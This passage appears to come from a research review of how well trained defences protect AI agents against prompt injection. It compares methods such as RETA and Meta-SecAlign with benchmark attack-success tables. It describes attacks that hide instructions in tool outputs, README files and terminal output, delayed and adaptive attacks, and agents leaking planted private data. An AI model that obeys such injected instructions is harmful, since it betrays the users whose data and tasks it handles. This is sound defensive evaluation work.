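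Training on the attacks that *AutoDojo* finds might help, but the attacker could then adapt to the retrained agent. A fair test of a trained agent has to run the adaptive attack against the finished model, as He and colleagues did with RETA. The attacker may also use skills learned on other tasks. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Climbing the Hill* that models trained to attack agents on one set of tasks also succeeded on others.

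### Models from the large developers

Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 was its most robust model at release. OpenAI trained it against the attacker model GPT-Red, and this counts as training on synthetic attacks. But Yin and colleagues note that OpenAI has released neither GPT-Red nor the details of its training. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the tasks depended on instructions in tool outputs, or how much the test attacks differed from those in training.

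Independent tests roughly indicate how well developers' training works. Three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, appear in several of the tests above with no added defence. For the last two rows, Szczepaniak and colleagues ran each model inside its developer's coding tool and hid the instruction in a project's README file.

| Test | What it adds | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
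|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, standard attack | – | 0.3% | 6.9% | – |
| *AutoDojo* | New wording, adaptive attacker | 1.8% | 8.7% | – |
| *INFUSE* | New places | 8.4% | – | 41.9% |
| Coding tool, immediate | New place | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Coding tool, delayed | New place and timing | 50% | 43% | 83% |

The tests use different tasks and software, so small differences between rows mean little. Each coding-tool figure comes from only 30 attempts, and the immediate attack was simple, so a cleverer one might have narrowed the gap. Even so, the jump in the last row is too large to be due to chance. Haiku resisted almost every attack on AgentDojo, even from an adaptive attacker, but sent out planted private data in half of the delayed attacks.

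*INFUSE*'s attacks succeeded less often than AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-4o-mini (33.8% vs. 58.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (23.2% vs. 50.4%), which suggests that *INFUSE*'s attacks are weaker on average. But they succeeded more often on Haiku (8.4% vs. 0.3%). One explanation is that Haiku's training covered attacks like AgentDojo's but not instructions hidden in files and terminal output. The difference in software could also be responsible.

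None of these models is its developer's flagship, and larger models may do better. But Grok-4.20 and GPT-4.1 both ignored every immediate attack in the paired test and still followed many delayed ones, which suggests that size alone isn't enough.

### How far each trained method has got

The table sorts the trained methods by the hardest step they have passed. A method passes a step if attack success drops to a few percent while the agent keeps most of its ability. The table omits SecAlign and StruQ because agents trained with them often failed before reading any injection.

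| Method | Hardest step passed | Results beyond that step |
|---|---|---|
| InstruCoT | Wording | No tests on agents |
| ACT | Wording, on some models | An adaptive attacker succeeded on 59.3% of cases with Qwen3-8B |
| Instruction Hierarchy, ReasAlign, EDIC | Tools and domain | Static attacks only |
| RAISED | Tools and domain | Adaptive test was uninformative |
| Meta-SecAlign | Tools and domain | 11.8% for delayed attacks; 12.5% on average for six adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, and 94.0% in SecPO's tests |
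| Self-reflection | Tools and domain | Adaptive attacks fell from 59.5% to 17.0% |
| IH-Challenge | Place, from user messages to tool outputs | No adaptive results for tool outputs |
| SecPO | Adaptive attacker, in part | The best of three adaptive attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time |
| RETA | Adaptive attacker, with new tools and domains | No results for delayed attacks |

RETA has the strongest result, because He and colleagues tested it in unfamiliar settings against attackers who adapted to the finished model, and each of the six attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time.

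However, the test was small. The hardest attack on the Qwen model succeeded in 3 of 40 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 20%. The history of image defences is another reason to wait for tests by attackers the defence's makers did not choose.

In RETA's ablation on Qwen, most of the improvement came from varied attacks, with the choice of tasks apparently unchanged. RETA's training tasks require the agent to follow some instructions from third parties, but nobody has repeated the training on tasks without such dependencies to see whether the agent would be less resistant.

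Attackers can also combine the steps in ways that none of these tests cover. Meta-SecAlign is the only method in the table with a result for delayed instructions, and that result comes from static attacks. An attacker who delayed an instruction and also rewrote it after each failure would presumably do better than 11.8%.
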